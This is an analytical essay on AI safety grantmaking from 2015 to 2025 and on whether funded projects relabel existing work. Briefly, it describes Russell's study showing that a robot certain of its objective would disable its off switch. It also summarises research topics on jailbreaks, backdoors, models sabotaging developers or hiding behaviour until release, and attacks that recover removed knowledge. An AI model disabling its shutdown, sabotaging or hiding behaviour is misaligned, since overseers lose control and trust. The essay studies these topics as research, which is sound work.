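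### Counting with random constraints

Ermon, also at Stanford, proposed to improve how autonomous agents estimate probabilities. In his abstract he divided existing methods into accurate ones that are too slow for large problems and faster ones that mostly lack guarantees. He wanted fast methods that also produced "certificates" of accuracy. The Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* gives his example of why this affects safety. If a car estimates a 0.01 chance that another driver will cut in, when the real chance is 0.1, it might make a fatal decision.

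"Closing the gap between short and long XORs for model counting", one of the four papers from the first year, shows what the research involved. Many questions about probability can be answered by counting the combinations of yes-or-no facts that satisfy a set of rules. A hundred such facts have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to list. Researchers instead add random constraints, each requiring either an even or an odd number of true facts within a randomly chosen subset. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, so about *S*/2*ᵐ* of the original *S* solutions remain after *m* constraints. If a solver can usually find a solution until about ten constraints are in place, *S* is roughly 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

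Traditionally, each constraint involves about half the facts, which slows the solver. Shorter constraints are faster, but they can remove solutions in clumps, making the count less reliable. Ermon's group showed that much shorter constraints could give the same accuracy guarantees.

This result is about counting and is useful wherever people use probability models. The other three papers are also about general methods for drawing conclusions from such models, and the institute's one-line descriptions of them mention no autonomous agents. Two of the four papers appeared at a conference in February 2016, again soon after the projects began. The group planned to explore decisions under uncertainty in the second year. The Stanford University staff profile *Stefano Ermon* describes his research as centered on "scalable and accurate inference in graphical models", motivated especially by environmental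 applications. That description fits the funded papers well, but the profile is undated, so it is only moderate evidence of what Ermon was doing before 2015.

Conventional funders were willing to pay for research of this kind. The grants database Grantome contains a US National Science Foundation abstract with sentences almost identical to some in Ermon's proposal. The abstract describes new algorithms for reasoning under uncertainty and lists medical diagnosis, information extraction and computer vision among their uses. The institute had hoped to avoid projects that the foundation would support, so the overlap raises a doubt about whether Ermon's project needed the institute's money. The shared wording does not establish that the same people wrote both texts or that the two grants paid for the same work.

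Ermon acknowledged that his methods could do only so much for safety. His slides, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (Ermon, 2017), list precise models and accurate reasoning as two requirements for safety and reliability. The funded papers address only the reasoning, and a car that reasons accurately can still crash if its model omits black ice. Ermon told the institute that if a model rests on incomplete data, the computed probability may have nothing to do with the real one.

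### Objects that a classifier has never seen

Dietterich, of Oregon State University, wanted to make AI systems safer when they meet "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers never anticipated. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the winners, he presented this as a new direction for the whole field. He said that researchers had moved from fully known worlds, such as chess, to worlds with known probabilities, and that the grant would now "launch work" on unknown unknowns.

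The project continued existing research. Thomas Dietterich's group already had methods and benchmarks for anomaly detection, the task of finding data points that do not belong with the rest. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that the group spent part of the first year rebuilding those benchmarks, which it had not planned to do, partly because reviewers had criticized an earlier journal draft. The group also refined the isolation forest, an existing method that splits data at random until each point stands alone and treats points that separate after only a few splits as anomalies. Its proposal had described several of these refinements. In the group's one listed paper, Siddiqui and colleagues explain why such methods can learn from as few as 500 to 2,000 examples.

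In the other part of the year's work, the group studied how classifiers handle kinds of objects missing from their training data. The group tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one, provided that new data resemble the old. It worked very well on familiar kinds of objects. On unfamiliar kinds, one standard classifier became more confident in its wrong answers with more training data. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs behaved similarly on images from the computer game NetHack. Standard tests, which use the same categories in training and testing, would not reveal this failure.

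By 2018 the group had a method with a guarantee, which it presented at a leading machine learning conference. An anomaly detector gives every object a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that catches, say, 99 percent of unfamiliar objects when nobody has labeled examples of them. The group's solution uses a large unlabeled sample and an estimate, *α*, of the share of unfamiliar objects in it. For any threshold, the share of unfamiliar objects that the system would miss is

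missed share = [*F*(all) − (1 − *α*) × *F*(familiar)] / *α*

where *F* is the share of objects scoring below the threshold. *F*(all) comes from the unlabeled sample and *F*(familiar) from labeled training data.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects from the road includes 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and 8,110 objects score below some threshold. If the labeled data show that 90 percent of familiar objects score below it, about 8,100 of those 8,110 are familiar. The system would miss the other ten, which are 1 percent of the unfamiliar objects, and would raise false alarms for the remaining 900 familiar ones. Dietterich's group showed that the guarantee still holds if *α* is too high, which makes the threshold more cautious, but someone has to know that *α* is not too low, and that may be difficult in the very situations the designers failed to foresee.

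The question and the evaluation both moved toward the safety problem described in the abstract, while the tools came from the group's existing work. It is less clear that the grant caused this change. Soon after Musk's gift to the institute, Oregon State University reported Dietterich's view that the most realistic risks of AI were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks. He therefore thought malfunction was important before the institute chose any winners, and might have studied it with other funding.

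### Robots that describe their routes

Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon used the CoBots, robots that carry items and guide visitors around a university building. They had been navigating on their own for several years and had traveled more than 1,000 kilometers. In her abstract, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (2016), she proposed to make such robots explain their choices so that people could question and correct them.

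The main paper, "Verbalization: Narration of Autonomous Mobile Robot Experience", presents an algorithm for describing how a robot reached its destination, which people otherwise wouldn't know. The algorithm divides the robot's numerical route log into segments and turns each into a sentence, with settings for how much detail to give, which part of the route to cover and how specific to be. A visitor might hear only how long the trip took, while a developer could get every corridor and the battery level. For a second paper, the group studied how people ask for more or less detail and trained a language model to convert their requests into the right settings.

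Both papers are about explaining what a robot did. Veloso had also proposed that robots explain why they made a choice, which is harder because a robot could describe its route fluently without revealing the reason for it. When Kumar's article appeared, the team was still working on explaining the reasons for the robots' routes and planned to work on corrections in ordinary language next. Neither abstract mentions safety, though a person who can find out where a robot has been is more likely to notice that something went wrong.

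Kumar describes this research as a "new direction" and attributes it to the robots' success at navigation, which had freed the team to study how the robots interact with people. If that is the whole explanation, the team might have made the change without the grant. Veloso said in the institute's announcement that she was glad of an opportunity to carry out research on transparency, which is consistent with either possibility. The papers appeared in July and August 2016, late enough for the grant to have affected them. A small grant could also have been enough to bring about the change, since the team could use the robots and logs it already had.

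### Learning what people want

Russell's abstract differs from the other four in how it treats progress in AI. He argued that better decision-making brings great benefits if a machine has the right objective, but may lead to worse outcomes if it has the wrong one. More accurate or more reliable algorithms would therefore not solve the problem he described, and could make it worse.

Russell proposed to extend inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a machine watches someone act and infers the goal that would make sense of those actions. The technique assumes that the person simply pursues the goal as well as possible. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" among the project's papers. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues instead modeled a game in which a person and a robot both want the person's goal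 achieved, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach. A cook working alone would chop an onion as fast as possible, but might slow down and exaggerate each movement if a robot were learning from her. The group proved that the best behavior in this game differs from the demonstrations that the older technique assumes.

Russell's group used a similar game to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot might estimate that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot announces the plan first, and the user stops it whenever it is bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain of its objective expects no benefit from waiting, and the group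 showed that a robot with a fixed objective would disable the switch. The advantage of waiting depends on the user recognizing bad plans, and it shrinks as the user makes more mistakes.

These questions differ from how to make a robot pursue a given goal more effectively, so it is easier to establish that this project was distinct than it is for the other four, but the effect of the grant is no easier to establish. On June 1, a month before the institute announced the winners, Krakovna (2015) announced a recording of a public lecture in which Russell discussed how to align machines' values with people's and called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". Russell had evidently taken up the subject already, and the grant may have let him do more work on it or do it sooner. In spring 2016 he taught a graduate course on it to about 20 doctoral students, who continued to meet weekly afterward.

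Even this project lists a paper that looks like ordinary AI research. The paper is about Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses actions by simulating many possible sequences of them. It may belong to the part of the proposal about machines with limited computing power, but someone who read only the title would not connect it with human values.

### No fairness research among the 37

None of the 37 project summaries describes fairness research. Vincent Conitzer came closest with his project on building moral judgment into AI, in which he mentions partiality as a common human mistake that a machine might help people avoid. Michael Webb's project concerned inequality, but it dealt with how to tax and redistribute income in an automated economy. Any relabeling among the 2015 winners must therefore have involved other kinds of research. Fairness researchers may have applied and lost, but the institute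 did not publish the rejected proposals.

### Limits of inferring relabeling from publications

A project that continues earlier work can still be relevant to safety. In the GiveWell account of August 2015, Open Philanthropy cited the projects of Veloso, Dietterich and Ermon as examples of several research directions it found particularly promising, though with low confidence. It valued Ermon's project because a system that can estimate its own uncertainty can ask for help.

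Publications are even less informative about what would have happened without the grant. Researchers often fund one paper from several sources, and neither the institute's lists nor the paper's acknowledgments show how much each source contributed. In 2016 Russell also received more than $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for a new research center, about 16 times his grant from the institute, so his later papers are poor evidence of what the smaller grant achieved. Papers from the first year include work that was nearly finished when the money arrived, which makes Platzer's and Ermon's projects look more like continuations than they might over the full three years.

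The wording of these documents can overstate or understate a project's connection with safety. Grantees wrote their progress reports for a funder that was about to decide on renewal, so they had good reason to point out every such connection. Dietterich's group, for example, described its plans for the second year as conditional on that decision. A report that often mentions safety can therefore describe work that any other funder would have supported. Researchers write conference papers for specialists in their own field, who may care little about safety, so a paper can be just what the funder wanted without using the word.

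The comparison also does not show which projects Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2017. None of the five is clearly a safety project in name only. Platzer's and Ermon's projects come closest, because their first-year papers most directly continue earlier work, but both men had stated their plans in their abstracts, and the reviewers chose to fund them. The five are also too few, and were too deliberately chosen, to estimate how common relabeling was among the other 32.

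The institute could make a much better comparison, because the full proposals include details of applicants' current research and funding. But according to GiveWell's account, only the summaries and technical abstracts could be made public.

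## How Open Philanthropy chose university research from 2017 to 2025

Open Philanthropy had more information than public summaries provide when it chose university research. In May 2017, the month after it published its concern about projects that might be about safety in name only, it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang, a professor at Stanford University, and three graduate students. Over the next eight years it also funded fellowships, a series of robustness projects and two open calls for technical research. These methods differed in how much its staff could learn about a project before funding it.

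### Grants to chosen professors

Open Philanthropy planned the Stanford grant as one of several to leading AI researchers. According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), Open Philanthropy hoped these grants would bring younger researchers into AI safety, lead to progress on technical problems and help establish the field.

Liang planned to start with some of four topics: robustness against adversarial attacks, verification of machine learning systems, systems that can tell how uncertain they are, and ways for people to set a system's goals in something like ordinary English. The first two were already established specialties. The list does not show whether the money would pay for new research.

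In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 so that he could spend substantial time on its review process. It asked him which problems he planned to work on, why he found them important and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers reviewed his proposal and were largely positive, although they disagreed with him and with each other about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy was "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests.

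Open Philanthropy did not try to settle the disagreements or fix a research agenda. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful, and Open Philanthropy could easily imagine changing its mind again. A long review of this kind protects a funder against researchers who have no interest in its problem. It protects less well against paying for work that an interested researcher would have done anyway, because a professor who chooses the topics can continue with existing ones.

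The grant, about $334,000 a year, was large enough to pay for a change of direction. It was roughly six times the average in the 2015 competition. At the hypothetical switching cost of $100,000 used earlier, a new topic would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. But Liang expected to spend only about a fifth of his research time on the agenda, so he could take it up without abandoning his other work.

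Open Philanthropy planned to discuss results with Liang every six months and to base renewal on his work so far, his next steps and how well the program had prepared students to enter the field. These criteria did not include what the group would have studied without the grant. Open Philanthropy thought the most likely reason to stop would be that Liang found alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, a poor fit for himself or his students. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records a renewal of $1,500,000 over three years, so Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied.

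Open Philanthropy also made two gifts to the University of California, Berkeley, worth $1,450,016 over four years. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan would each spend about 20 percent of their time, with help from four graduate students, studying how a badly specified objective can make a robot behave in undesirable ways. Their question was about safety from the start, like Russell's in 2015. They could change their focus during the grant, so a reviewer could not have treated a departure from the plan as a warning sign.

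Dewey's experience of the 2015 competition may have influenced how he handled the Stanford grant, but Open Philanthropy did not say so. The planning grant to Liang also came a month before the concern was published.

### Fellowships and robustness research

A fellowship funder selects a person. Open Philanthropy announced in a newsletter that its AI fellowship would support four promising machine learning researchers. Applicants who do not have to promise a particular project have less to relabel. Reviewers can examine applicants' records and ask about their interests, but cannot check research they have not yet planned.

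The same newsletter announced grants to MIT and the University of Tübingen for robustness research. They belonged to a series of three-year grants from around 2021, and the stated reason was nearly identical each time. For example, Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021) gives the purpose as research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

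| Researcher | University | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |

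These six grants total about $3.3 million, an average of about $183,000 a year each. Open Philanthropy itself used the phrase about AI safety to describe research by people it had chosen, whose publications it could read. If it paid for ordinary robustness research, it probably did so knowingly.

Open Philanthropy explained this reasoning more fully when it gave Stanford $100,000 for machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work, and it expected such work to be very important for AI safety. It also thought more money for the area would move the field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge". The funder was openly supporting research already under way, so any added benefit would come from extra work the money made possible, in Boneh's group or elsewhere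 in the field.

Brendel, Jia and Tsipras were early in their careers, when a grant may have more influence on what a researcher studies next. Open Philanthropy also continued to support some robustness researchers after their first grants. It gave Carnegie Mellon University $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan's work on inputs designed to make models fail, and described the grant as following its August 2021 support. It gave the University of California, Santa Cruz $114,000, mainly for two graduate students working on robustness with Cihang Xie, whose research it had first supported in January 2021.

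### The 2021 call for alignment projects

In 2021 Open Philanthropy also invited applications for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. It had thought deep learning was underrepresented among the winners of the 2015 competition. The deep learning requirement would probably have excluded a project like Platzer's first-year work on proofs about moving machines.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports awards of $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy said the projects could help it understand alignment and make progress on it. The 24 named recipients are mostly university professors, grouped by research direction. Seven worked on improving human feedback and another seven on "truthful and honest AI". The second group included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had contributed to Russell's 2015 project.

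Reviewers could use these directions to judge whether a proposal was on topic, but a direction can be interpreted as broadly as the 2015 topics. For instance, a group already studying why software makes factual errors when summarizing news articles could describe the same experiments as research on truthful AI. The list of awards contains no evidence that any recipient did this.

### The 2025 call

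Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, nearly three times what the 2021 call had awarded. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing costs, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organization.

The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favorites, including tests of whether AI systems could secretly sabotage their developers' work. It set a high bar for three others and expected to fund some research outside the list.

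Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and invite the stronger applicants to send a research plan, timeline and budget. For small grants, it expected this information and a short video call to be enough to decide. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the risks that motivated the call.

Open Philanthropy deliberately made it easy to apply to its call. It encouraged researchers to send an expression of interest even if they were unsure that their project fitted, partly because it wanted to learn how much demand there was (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The 300-word form also made it easy for a group to submit a project already under way on the chance that it would qualify, so the selection depended heavily on the reviewers' criteria.

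### Wanted and unwanted versions of the same topic

Open Philanthropy (2025) published those criteria in a long guide to the 21 areas. For many topics, it distinguished the research it wanted from similar research it wanted less or would not fund. Some of these distinctions were eligibility requirements, and others were only preferences.

| Topic | Less wanted or ineligible | Wanted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
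| Making models break their rules | Prompts that ask for something harmful | Ordinary inputs that trigger misbehavior by accident | Preference |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Training a model not to reveal it | Removal that withstands an attacker with full access to the model | Requirement |
| Misleading explanations | Reasons made up after the model has its answer | Hidden information that the model uses to reach its answer | Requirement |
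| Models that exploit their training | Flaws in software that imitates human ratings | Mistakes by the human raters themselves | Requirement |
| Using a model's internal workings | A method tested without strong competitors | A comparison with the best methods that ignore the internals | Requirement |
| Finding what internal activity represents | Small changes that improve a standard score | A substantially different method | Preference |

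The row on breaking rules concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make such a model do something its developers tried to prevent. In an ordinary jailbreaking study, researchers write prompts for, say, bomb-making instructions and count how often the model complies.

Open Philanthropy also required that the model violate its rules competently, by taking actions that served some goal. A made-up fact or a misunderstood request did not count, because Open Philanthropy expected such failures to become rarer as models became more capable. Among eligible projects, it preferred those about misbehavior that nobody was trying to cause. Its examples still included a proposal to build harder and more realistic jailbreaking tasks, so a group could win money for a jailbreaking study if the study met the competence requirement.

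A group that wanted to study accidents would need different data. It might collect records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) doing ordinary work for real users. It would discard every case in which someone had tried to trick the agent, then search the rest for actions that pursued a forbidden goal. Open Philanthropy noted that finding enough records would be difficult, and a group switching to this topic could not avoid that work by rewriting the introduction to its proposal.

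The requirement for removing knowledge is stricter still, because Open Philanthropy specified the test. Suppose researchers remove 100 facts about dangerous viruses from a model, then give an attacker the complete model and 80 of the facts. The attacker retrains the model on those 80, or uses any other method, and then asks it about the other 20. If it answers correctly, the model must still have contained those facts, since the attacker never had them. A paper showing only that the model no longer answers questions about viruses would not meet the requirement. Open Philanthropy cited evidence that existing methods fail this test.

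Researchers can often match a topic name by rewriting an introduction, but these contrasts concern a study's inputs, comparison or measurement. Adding "accidental" to a jailbreaking proposal does little for the applicant if the methods still consist of prompts asking how to build a bomb. A reviewer can notice the mismatch without knowing the applicant's motives or earlier work. Once the paper appears, the funder can also check whether it contains the promised test.

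The stricter criteria may have a large effect on incentives. Suppose again that a grant is worth $200,000 and changing topic costs $100,000. If a relabeled proposal has a 20 percent chance of winning and a new project has 15 percent, relabeling is worth $40,000 on average and changing topic only $15,000. If the stricter criteria reduce the relabeled proposal's chance to 5 percent, relabeling is worth $10,000 and the new project becomes the better choice. These probabilities are invented, and Open Philanthropy has not published the success rates needed to estimate the real ones.

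Familiar robustness research also fit the 2025 criteria less well than those of 2021. Open Philanthropy wrote that adversarial training, the standard practice of retraining a model on inputs that fooled it, generalizes poorly in language models and reduces their general capabilities. It asked for alternatives, so a routine improvement to adversarial training would have been a poor fit however its authors described it.

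A skilled writer could meet some of the other criteria with a good paragraph, even for a project that had begun a year earlier. Applicants studying whether models can hide dangerous behavior until their developers release them had to describe how their experiment related to that concern. Those proposing a new way to find what a model's internal activity represents had to state which weakness of the leading method they would address.

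Even the strictest contrasts test whether research is relevant, not whether it would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy explained many of its criteria by citing recent papers and suggested that applicants extend them. Researchers who wrote those papers could submit the study they were already planning and meet every condition. Open Philanthropy would then have paid for relevant work that might have happened anyway, an outcome it had been willing to accept in 2015.

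Open Philanthropy justified the contrasts in terms of which research it considered most useful, and did not mention relabeling. For example, it limited one topic to hidden information in a model's reasoning because it thought other researchers had neglected this problem and that it was both riskier and easier to fix than related ones. The criteria may discourage relabeling even if no one designed them to do so.

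### The costs of detailed criteria

A detailed specification can exclude good research that its writers did not foresee. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that its list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew, and that it did not consider these areas objectively the most important. It set a high bar for three topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, where a funder's existing knowledge is probably least useful.

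The guide's section on backdoors contains another possible example. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and researchers plant backdoors to test whether safety methods can find them. Open Philanthropy wanted studies in which the attacker has complete control of the model. It gave low priority to studies in which the attacker can only tamper with the human ratings used in training, and said they might be ineligible. This preference suited its main worry, that models might develop hidden goals by themselves, but some real attackers would only be able to tamper with the ratings.

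In 2017 Liang could argue with Dewey about which problems were worth studying, but an applicant with 300 words has less chance to persuade a reviewer that the criteria are wrong. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns of a related mistake, the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

Detailed criteria also show applicants which words to use. The guide lists preferred terms, suggested projects and papers to build on, and Open Philanthropy advised researchers with established interests to search it for matching keywords. Researchers can use the guide to check honestly whether a project fits, but they can also copy a term like "competent violations" into an old proposal, and a reviewer will notice only by reading the methods closely.

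That takes time, and Open Philanthropy had few people to do it. Before the call opened, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the foundation's work for a year or two. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. So more staff would not have been enough without more good proposals.

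The call brought in more proposals than the team could examine. Coefficient Giving wrote in a late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), that the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. The foundation made more than 200 technical safety grants that year. If three people had handled them all, each would have completed more than one a week, in addition to rejecting applications and advising grantees. That would have left little time to compare a proposal with an applicant's earlier papers.

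Clear criteria save some of this time, because a reviewer can reject a project that lacks a required comparison without studying its history. But a rushed reviewer may rely more on familiar vocabulary. Coefficient Giving also sped up approvals, changing the process for the 2025 call, and by 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). When Dewey investigated Liang's grant, two technical advisers also reviewed the proposal.

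### Results of the call and plans for another

Applications closed on April 15, 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the form stayed open until July 15 for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest. Applicants can use such a revision to improve the experiment, though some may improve only the wording.

In his letter, the chief executive said the call helped to more than triple the foundation's technical safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures cover all its grants in the area, so they do not show how much the call itself awarded. Good Ventures lists $1,100,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won two grants through it, according to a September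 2025 university notice that Granted AI reproduces. None of these sources compares a funded project with the recipients' earlier work.

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving hoped to update the call and reopen it, perhaps permanently. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the grantmaking team, lists writing a section of a future call as a possible task. But the foundation's 2026 announcements do not include a new open call for technical research, and staff time remained scarce. Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate, and that its biggest constraint was people, not money.

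It has instead put more effort into creating organizations. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. A staff member explained in a 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the AI teams had turned toward recruiting founders because they had not received good applications for many of the projects they wanted. A new organization has no earlier research program to relabel, but the staff member warned that finding its founder takes far more staff time per dollar than judging an application.

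## The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

Open Philanthropy also recommended $5 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science in the United States, to regrant to university researchers through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF and its reviewers chose the projects, drawing on research communities that had used the word "safety" long before anyone funded work on the risks of advanced AI.

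### A letter without new money

NSF's own interest went back to a Dear Colleague Letter, a notice that tells researchers which topics the agency would like to see in proposals. NSF published it on August 28, 2015, eight weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced its winners. The letter, *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* (2015), asked for AI systems that recognize their own limits and predict when they will break down. It listed five topics: measuring uncertainty about performance, self-diagnosis, ensuring good behavior after deployment, self-inspection and repair, and changing a system's behavior when it does not act as expected.

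Stuart Russell had urged safety language for this call, and Hector Munoz-Avila, the official who had approached Russell, was one of its two named contacts. Open Philanthropy concluded from this episode that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on federal calls than it had expected.

The letter came with no dedicated funding. NSF explained that the topics already fell within an existing program, Robust Intelligence, and that proposals would compete with all others in that program. It might return any that lacked a clear connection to the program. In effect, the agency relabeled part of its existing funding. A group with a Robust Intelligence project could add a paragraph on self-assessment to its next proposal, but because no funds were reserved for the topic, this could at most slightly improve the proposal's chances.

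Within a few years, NSF offered funding for a similar idea. Its 2018 call, *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, sought robots, vehicles and power grids that can detect their own limits and adapt to changing conditions. One example was a self-driving car that can detect when the weather or its own condition makes self-driving unwise. Robotics researchers could win federal grants for this kind of work well before NSF had a program with "safe" in its name.

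### The argument over seeking federal money

In January 2022, *Action* (Murphy, 2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help persuade NSF to spend more on AI safety. The agency was collecting suggestions for the 2023 topics of its Convergence Accelerator, which picks new themes each year. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had started the campaign, wrote that an earlier coordinated response had led NSF to choose disinformation as a theme for 2021, which brought $9 million in funding, some of it for her own research. She hoped that a safety theme would lead more researchers to learn about AI safety and possibly move into it.

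A commenter called Larks expected researchers to relabel existing work for the program. Larks argued that at least four large private funders already wanted to support AI safety, could not find enough good applicants, and made decisions quickly, whereas NSF took more than six months. Strong safety researchers would therefore apply to the private funders, and the federal money would go largely to "existing academics in related fields who are able to reframe their research". Larks also argued that NSF's reviewers might have prestigious qualifications but little understanding of the problem, so they would not notice the reframing.

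This prediction assumes that most people capable of good safety research already knew the private funders. A professor who had never heard of them, or whose university valued federal grants over private ones, might still have chosen NSF. Murphy accepted that the money could dilute the field and that some would be wasted, but he thought the chance of more good research was worth it. He also doubted that private money would stay plentiful if interest in AI risk grew.

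Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He said he had talked to people at several organizations that had accepted government grants, and he thought all of them had regretted it because the grants strongly distorted their research. He also said agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields, citing nanotechnology, and he feared that prestigious research on the dangers of AI could speed up an arms race to build it.

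Habryka called this a very rough outline and never filled it in. His conversations are hard to weigh as evidence because he gave no names or numbers, and because people with easy access to private money have more reason than most academics to regret a federal grant's paperwork and compromises.

Murphy also published *Action* on LessWrong, where the discussion was more about status. One participant said an NSF grant marks a subject as a legitimate line of inquiry, which could make safety research more persuasive to policymakers. Another thought the AI safety community exaggerated academia's bad incentives and undervalued having many more intelligent people work on the problem. A skeptic replied that academics might settle on current ways of understanding the problem and be slow to accept better ones.

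The most detailed comment came from someone who was not much bothered by grants for unimportant research. They expected a lot of money to go to pointless projects and a smaller amount to very valuable ones, and they thought the field would grow and the overall risk would fall. But they leaned slightly against seeking the money, because NSF might fund actively dangerous research and because a large number of papers that missed the point could undermine the legitimacy the campaign was meant to gain.

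As a compromise, Murphy suggested that NSF restrict its grants to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. He thought that most people in the AI safety community agreed this was useful, and that a concrete topic would make it harder to relabel existing research as safety work.

### The comparison with nanotechnology

Complaints about relabeling in nanotechnology are easy to find. According to Slate (2016), US agencies took up the word in the late 1990s, and one researcher called it "a 14-letter fast-track to funding." *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) quotes Eric Drexler, who popularized the term, as saying that scientists were relabeling work they had been doing for decades. Congress had recently set aside $2.4 billion for nanotechnology.

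In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. She distinguished the field's social boundary, which determines who belongs, from its symbolic boundary, which determines what the label means. Futurists and government officials were the first to widen both, to attract money and prestige. Grodal found that communities only weakly attached to the field then pursued their own interests, even when this meant that the label no longer matched the people using it.

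Grodal's second finding supports Habryka and Larks, because it describes how outsiders come to use a label that attracts funding. Her first finding is harder to reconcile with Habryka's version, in which government agencies enter a field from outside and derail it. In her account, officials were central to nanotechnology from early on, and they and the visionaries widened the label together. Something similar happened in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute wrote the broad call of 2015, and Russell, one of the people most concerned about advanced AI, encouraged NSF to adopt its language.

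Scientists also had their own reasons for using the word "nanotechnology." *The ennobling unity of science and technology*, a history of nanotechnology at the US Department of Energy, finds that scientists there used it in the 1990s as one of several equally valid ways to reframe materials science, partly to show that state-supported basic research had economic value. This is a fairly clear case of new language for existing work, though the history covers how scientists presented a whole discipline and does not measure what individual grants changed.

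A label that begins as a way to raise money can still change research later. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) argues that a term like "nanotechnology" first attracts resources for new fields, which may then become productive in their own right, and also puts pressure on those fields to show that their work is relevant. The blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* describes a scientist who was asked what would happen if the word "nanotechnology" guaranteed that a grant application would fail. On reflection, he doubted his first thought, which was that scientists would just relabel their work again and carry on as before.

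The comparison therefore supports a prediction that some NSF grantees would adopt the word "safety" for existing work, but it gives little support to the claim that federal money would ruin the field. The comparison is also imperfect because much of chemistry and physics already deals with objects of the right size to count as nanotechnology, whereas an applicant for safety money has to argue that a project would prevent some kind of harm.

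### What NSF asked for in 2023

The NSF issued the call on February 27, 2023, through a different program from the one Murphy had in mind. The LessWrong post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the call, mentions a year of negotiation and describes Open Philanthropy's support as essential. It is unclear whether the 2022 campaign made any difference.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines a learning-enabled system as one with machine learning components inside it, such as a car that uses a trained network to recognize pedestrians. The agency planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It offered two sizes of grant:

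| | Foundation projects | Synergy projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1,500,000 |
| **Duration** | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| **Awards at each deadline** | Up to five | Up to four |
| **Testing** | Simulation, prototypes and integration with real systems | Must include experiments on a real system |

These grants were large enough to cover the cost of changing research topics. At the switching cost of $100,000 assumed earlier, a new topic would be worthwhile for an $800,000 grant if it raised the chance of winning by about one-seventh, for instance from 14 to 16 percent. The 2015 grants required a far larger increase.

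NSF chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures had little say. They could observe the review and read unattributed reviews, and they would later receive the grantees' reports. NSF program officers usually consult three to ten outside experts on each proposal. NSF's control protected the competition from a private donor's preferences. It also kept Open Philanthropy from questioning applicants about their interests, as it had done with Percy Liang.

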